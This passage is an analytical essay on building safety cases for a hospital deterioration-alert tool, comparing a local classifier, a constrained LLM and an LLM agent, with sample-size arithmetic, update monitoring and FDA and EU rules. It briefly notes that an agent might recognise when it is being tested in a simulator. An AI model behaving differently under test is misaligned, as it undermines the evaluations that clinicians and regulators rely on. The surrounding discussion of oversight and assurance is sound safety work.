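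Relins and Birks's rule is too strict if the aim is to know the error rate. It would classify CADENCE, the payment forecaster at Slope, as a general-purpose system because an LLM labels the transactions, but Slope can still measure the error rate by comparing the final forecasts with the payments that arrive. The rule is useful as a warning about updates, since a new version of the LLM could label transactions differently and change the error rate.

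Aguirre's view needs a condition as well, because good components don't guarantee a good system. If five tools work in sequence and each is right 98% of the time, all five are right only about 90% of the time, assuming their errors are independent. The errors may not be independent, because a mistake by one tool changes the input to the next, and that input may be unlike anything the next tool was tested on. An operator who joins narrow tools therefore needs to measure the error rate of the whole chain. If the chain can also act without a person's approval, the tests have to cover those actions too.

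## Safety cases for three versions of the same hospital tool

A hospital that wants to use a prediction tool has to persuade its board, and often a regulator, that the tool is safe enough. Test results alone aren't enough, because the hospital also has to explain why results from last year's patients apply to next year's. A safety case presents both the results and the explanation.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

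Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, reviewed 112 studies and built a template from three parts. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is an established fact, such as a test result. An argument is the reason for thinking that the evidence supports the claim. Claims about AI systems should also name the setting, since a model that is safe on one ward may not be safe on another. For an alarm that warns of deteriorating patients, one strand of a safety case might be:

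| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Setting | Adult general wards of one hospital, where a nurse receives every alert |
| Claim | The model flags at least 80% of patients who deteriorate, with at most five false alarms per correct alert |
| Evidence | Results for last year's patients, whose records the developers didn't use in training |
| Argument | Next year's patients and treatments will be much like last year's |
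| Remaining doubt | The hospital is about to open a dialysis unit |

Safety engineers call such doubts "argument defeaters". *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes a template for them, which was discussed in workshops with military and outside experts. The hospital can answer the doubt about dialysis with new evidence or narrow the claim to exclude dialysis patients.

Many published safety cases are weaker than this. Lee, Zhu and colleagues found that published cases often claim a system is no worse than an alternative without establishing how safe that alternative is. At most a tenth of the studies link their claims to monitoring after release.

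For models that learn from data, the University of York has a more detailed method called AMLAS. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages, which on the ward would go roughly like this:

1. Scoping: decide what the wider system needs from the model. Here, someone has to examine a deteriorating patient in time.
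2. Requirements: turn that need into something measurable, such as the 80% in the table.
3. Data: show that the records cover the ward's patients, and keep the test records separate.
4. Learning: train the model and justify the choices made.
5. Verification: have people other than the developers test the model on records that the developers didn't use.
6. Deployment: test the model within the hospital's own systems, predict how it will go wrong, and monitor it in use.

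AMLAS takes a lot of work even for a small component. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies it to the pedestrian detector in an emergency braking system, counts 34 pieces of evidence. AMLAS covers only the learned component of a system, and Hawkins and colleagues wrote it mainly for models trained once on labelled examples.

### Three designs for one job

The hospital in this example, its figures and the three tools are invented. The hospital treats 10,000 patients a year on its general wards. About 2% of them, or 200, deteriorate, meaning they die, have a cardiac arrest or need an emergency transfer to intensive care.

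Version A is a gradient boosting model trained on the hospital's own records. Version B is a supplier's LLM that reads each patient's notes and measurements. The surrounding software limits its output to a single probability, which the hospital recalibrates with two parameters fitted to local outcomes. Version C is an agent built on the same LLM. It decides which parts of the record to read, orders blood tests and alerts a nurse when it judges that a patient is getting worse.

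| Claim to support | A: local classifier | B: LLM limited to a probability | C: agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate on this ward | Stored records, then a silent trial | The same | Supervised use on real patients |
| Calibration by subgroup | Observed and predicted deteriorations in each group | The same, after recalibration | The same for any probability it gives, but its own orders affect the data |
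| Behaviour under distribution shift | Comparison of new patients with the training data | Comparison with local test data | Also needs checks for changes that the agent causes |
| Limits on action | It returns a number | Software blocks everything but a number | A list of permitted tests and a cap on orders |
| Detection of failure | Weekly counts of misses and false alarms | The same, plus nightly reruns on stored records | Also needs clinicians to review its actions |
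| Effect of a supplier's update | None, if the hospital trains the model itself | Rerun the tests and recalibrate | Start a new supervised trial |

The hospital can reuse most of A's test plan for B, including the patients, outcomes, alarm threshold and subgroups, but it has to produce new results. B lacks evidence for AMLAS's data and learning stages because the hospital doesn't know what the LLM learned from, so the hospital has to rely more on verification and monitoring. The missing evidence matters, but its absence is tolerable if the tests are good, because the records of Epic's first sepsis model show that knowing a model's origins doesn't guarantee a correct error rate.

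C's safety case loses much more. The hospital can still use A's outcome data to check C's alarms, but alarms are only part of what C does. AMLAS depends on a requirement for a defined output, and C's output is a sequence of actions that varies in length and content.

### How many clean cases are enough?

Some failures should almost never happen, such as attaching one patient's score to another patient or ordering a dangerous test. Suppose the true rate of such a failure is *p* and the cases are independent. The chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

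(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

With 300 clean cases, the bound is 1%. To claim a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000, the hospital needs about 30,000 clean cases. If one case fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the same claim needs about 47,000 cases.

The rule doesn't suit missed deteriorations, because every model misses some. The hospital needs an ordinary confidence interval instead. If a model catches 160 of the 200 patients who deteriorate in a year, its sensitivity is 80%, with an interval from about 74% to 85%.

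The cases also have to be independent and representative. If the tool gives a score every hour and patients stay for three days, 30,000 scores come from only about 400 patients. A model that misjudges a patient one hour will probably misjudge the same patient the next, so the number of patients is a safer guide to the amount of evidence than the number of scores.

Representative cases are easy to find for A and B. Each case is one patient's record up to a certain hour, and the hospital already has records with known outcomes. Three years of admissions would supply 30,000 patients for either model to score. A silent trial on current patients would then show whether anything has changed since those records were made.

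For C, one case is a whole sequence of decisions. An agent that picks among five actions at each of ten steps has 5^10, or nearly 10 million, possible sequences. Most will never occur, but a dangerous one may be rare enough to be missing from any sample. Stored records are of limited use because the agent may order a lactate test that no doctor ordered, and the record will contain no result for it. A simulator could generate the result, but Hawkins and colleagues require evidence that a simulator resembles the real setting, and the agent might recognise that it is being tested.

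That leaves supervised use on real patients, with a nurse approving each order. At 10,000 patients a year, collecting 30,000 cases would take three years, and the supplier would probably replace the LLM before the trial ended. The trial also wouldn't show how safe the agent would be without a nurse checking it.

Someone also has to decide which of C's orders were mistakes. Hospital records show whether a patient went to intensive care, but doctors can disagree about whether a blood test was worth ordering. Lee, Zhu and colleagues face this problem in their worked example, where GPT-4o replaces one of two people who score bids for government contracts. On 200 artificial bids, reviews by a person and the LLM had an inconsistency of 2.8%, compared with 3.0% for two people. The researchers conclude that the new process is at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one. Such a small difference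 could easily be chance, and two reviewers can agree and both be wrong. A hospital that judged C's orders by how often doctors agreed with them could likewise miss orders that C and the doctors both got wrong.

### Subgroups and changing patients

Calibration by subgroup is hard to establish even for A. Suppose 5% of the hospital's patients are on dialysis and deteriorate at the average rate. That is 500 patients and about ten deteriorations a year. Even if the model predicted ten and ten occurred, the 95% interval for the ratio of observed to expected cases would run from about 0.5 to 1.8, so the true risk could be almost twice the predicted risk. The hospital would have to pool several years of data, use results from similar hospitals or leave dialysis patients out of the claim.

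B has the same problem, and its two-number recalibration can't correct one group separately. With C, the groups may also receive different tests. If the agent orders fewer tests for patients whose notes are short, it will have less information about them and detect fewer of its own mistakes.

Hawkins and colleagues recommend dealing with distribution shift by checking that new inputs stay close to the training data and planning a response for when they don't. Their example is a self-driving car that hands control to a person when the light gets too low. The hospital can check A's inputs by comparing ages, laboratory values and missing measurements with those in the training table. It can't compare B's inputs with the LLM's training text, so it has to compare them with data from the patients in its own tests. Changes in wording are also harder to measure than changes in blood pressure. A new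 template for nurses' notes could alter B's scores even if the patients are no sicker.

C can cause a shift by itself. In the hospital's old records, a lactate order often means that a doctor was already worried. Once the agent orders lactate tests routinely, an order no longer means this. A model that learned the old connection would overestimate risk, even if all of C's orders were sensible.

### What the tool can do

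A and B can only return a number, so the claim that they won't order a harmful test is easy to support. Lee, Zhu and colleagues distinguish limits that outside software enforces from limits that depend on a model's behaviour, such as a trained tendency to refuse. Enforced limits make a much stronger safety case because engineers can inspect the software. Nurses could still rely too much on a low score.

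The hospital can also enforce limits on C, for instance by accepting orders only from a list of 12 blood tests and at most two orders per patient per day. These limits would prevent excessive testing, but not errors of omission. For example, C might order a test and wait four hours for the result when it should have called a nurse at once.

One solution is to keep B running separately, so that it scores every patient each hour and alerts the nurse regardless of what the agent decides. The evidence for B would then also support C's alarm, provided the hospital rechecks B's calibration once the agent's orders appear in the records. The new evidence would mainly need to cover the agent's orders.

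Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, give a more general reason for such limits. They prove that no algorithm can always tell beforehand whether an agent with a general-purpose computer will run a dangerous program. Their proof uses an agent that runs a harmless program and, if that program finishes, runs a dangerous one. Predicting whether the agent will run the dangerous program requires predicting whether the harmless one ever finishes, and no algorithm can do that for every program. If memory and time are limited, an algorithm can answer the question in principle, but the calculation can still take too long to be practical.

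The title overstates what this means for a hospital. The proof rules out a method that works for all agents, but it doesn't rule out a proof about one particular agent. It also depends on the general-purpose computer, whereas B makes a single pass through its network, which Franco and Gershenson accept is a bounded computation. If C can only choose from the list of 12 tests, the hospital can check that every test is safe without predicting which one C will pick. But Franco and Gershenson also prove that agents which are safe separately can be unsafe together, so the hospital would need a new safety case if it added a second agent, such as one that manages drugs.

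### The price of two points of sensitivity

Suppose that, with equal numbers of false alarms, A catches 80% of the patients who deteriorate and B catches 82%. If 200 of 10,000 patients deteriorate each year, A misses four more of them than B. Nurses would notice some of these patients anyway, but A's stronger safety case would have to make up for the rest.

The four-patient difference could also be due to chance. B might catch 12 patients whom A misses, while A catches eight whom B misses, and a split like that could easily occur by chance. If the models kept disagreeing at these rates, the hospital would need data on about 960 deteriorating patients, or 48,000 patients in all, before a 95% interval for the difference excluded zero.

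B's advantage could also disappear after an update. AI systems often depend on an LLM that the supplier can change without the owner's agreement, as Lee, Zhu and colleagues point out. Suppose an update cuts B's sensitivity from 82% to 62%. B is then 18 points worse than A, having been 2 points better. If *f* is the share of the year that B spends in this state, the two versions break even when

2 × (1 − f) = 18 × f, so f = 0.1

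B is therefore the better choice only if the hospital finds and fixes such failures within about five weeks in any year. Counting missed patients may not reveal a failure that quickly. About 19 patients deteriorate in five weeks, and B would normally miss three or four of them. After the bad update it would miss about seven, which staff could put down to bad luck.

A nightly rerun is much faster. The hospital keeps a fixed set of records, including those of last year's 200 deteriorating patients, and has B score them every night. If the model hasn't changed, the scores stay the same apart from tiny numerical differences. After the bad update, B would miss about 40 more of the 200 on the first night, and the hospital could switch to A the next morning. It could also require the supplier to keep the old version available until the new one passes, or run an open model on its own computers so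 no supplier can change it.

Hawkins and colleagues require developers to repeat the deployment stage for every update. This is practical for B, where most of the work is automatic. For C, a rerun on stored records tests little beyond the agent's first action, because its later actions depend on results the records may not contain. Each update to C would therefore make much of the evidence from the supervised trial out of date.

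### When many hospitals use one model

Suppose 100 hospitals each train their own version of A, and each model has a 1% chance per year of a serious failure. On average, one hospital a year has a failure. If all 100 use one copy of B with the same 1% chance, the average is still one hospital a year, but the failures happen at all 100 hospitals together, about once every 100 years.

The average understates the harm from the shared failure, because hospitals often help each other by taking patients or lending staff, which is harder when all of them have missed their sickest patients. A backup built on the same LLM might fail on the same day, so a hospital that uses B would be better protected with A as its backup than with another LLM product.

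Sharing a model also makes failures easier to find, if the hospitals share their results. Together, the 100 hospitals have 20,000 deteriorations a year, or about 55 a day. The bad update would raise the number of misses from about ten a day to 21, which someone watching the total could notice within days. But a failure that affects only one hospital may not show up in the total. A test of 30,000 patients across 100 hospitals includes only 300 from each. If it finds no failures, it limits the average failure rate to 1 in 10,000, but the rate at any one hospital could still be as high as 1 in 100.

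General models make this kind of sharing more likely because a few suppliers serve most users. However, hospitals can share a narrow model just as widely. When Covid-19 arrived, the number of alerts from Epic's sepsis model jumped in many hospitals at once.

### What device regulators ask

In the United States, makers of many medical devices use the 510(k) route to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Version A fits this system well. The FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, according to a government spokesperson quoted by MedTech Dive.

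American law exempts some software that advises clinicians if, among other conditions, they can review the basis for the advice themselves. The FDA updated its guidance on this exemption in January 2026, and *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* (Carey) reports that the change could allow wider use of LLMs in radiology. A nurse who receives an urgent alert may have no time to review its basis, so the maker of a deterioration alarm can't assume it is exempt.

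The FDA has no specific rules for generative AI yet. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which it describes as neither draft nor final guidance. The paper proposes judging risk on two scales. One measures the consequences of relying on a wrong output, and the other has four levels of activity: giving information, directing an action, acting under a clinician's supervision and acting alone (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*).

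A wrong answer about a deteriorating patient can be fatal, so all three versions are at the severe end of the first scale. A and B have the same level of activity if they send the same message, whether it gives information ("Risk of deterioration 18%") or directs an action ("call the emergency team now"). C acts under supervision if a nurse approves its orders, and alone if nobody does. By this measure, risk increases from B to C but not from A to B.

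According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the device's manufacturer would have to evaluate the finished device, not the foundation model itself. This suits B, whose finished form is a predictor. It isn't clear that B counts as generative, because the discussion paper's definition, quoted in Eglovitch's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026), refers to models that generate synthetic content. B's LLM could generate such content, but the device doesn't.

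The FDA is considering methods such as tests on stored patient data, silent trials and prospective studies. It also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. This matters most for C, which is the hardest to test beforehand. Lenz notes that the FDA has suggested this trade before but has been reluctant to make it in practice. A pilot programme called TEMPO already lets some companies collect data from real use without prior authorisation, and one participant provides therapy through an AI voice agent.

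For supplier updates, the FDA proposes letting LLM developers voluntarily send it confidential information about their models. Filing this information wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to show that the device is safe (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that healthcare providers want to go further and make developers responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. That seems reasonable for B's LLM, which a hospital can test but not repair, although only the hospital could check the error rate on its own wards.

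Device makers can agree with the FDA on a plan for future changes, and changes that follow the plan need no new submission. For B, the plan could include the nightly rerun, a minimum sensitivity and recalibration. It couldn't describe the supplier's future changes, because the device maker doesn't know what they will be.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation classifies software by how its output is used. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa, or a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death, so all three versions would need an assessment by an outside body before sale. A hospital that builds A for its own patients may be able to use an exemption for in-house devices if no equivalent product on the market meets those patients' needs. The exemption fits B and C less well because they depend on another company's model. The EU AI Act, as adopted in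 2024, treats devices that need an outside assessment as high-risk and requires logs and human oversight for them. These duties were due to start in August 2027, but in 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them.

No LLM-based predictor of deterioration appears to have FDA authorisation. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI. But in June 2026 the company UpDoc announced what it describes as the first cleared device with an LLM that talks to patients, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026). The device helps adults with diabetes adjust their insulin.

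The two statements may differ over what counts as a generative device. The FDA's summary says that a clinician sets each patient's treatment plan, and it lists the conversation service separately from the clinical one. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) interprets the LLM as a conversational layer around the clinician's dosing rules. On that reading, the LLM talks to the patient but doesn't choose the dose or predict who will deteriorate.

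The closest precedent for B's combination of broad training and fixed output is a chest X-ray tool. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) reports that the FDA cleared the tool in September 2026 and that it is reportedly among the first chest X-ray tools derived from a foundation model. It detects abnormalities in images, so it isn't an LLM. But B's maker might not need an LLM precedent. UpDoc won clearance by comparison with d-Nav, an older insulin system, and B's maker could try the same with a conventional deterioration alarm.
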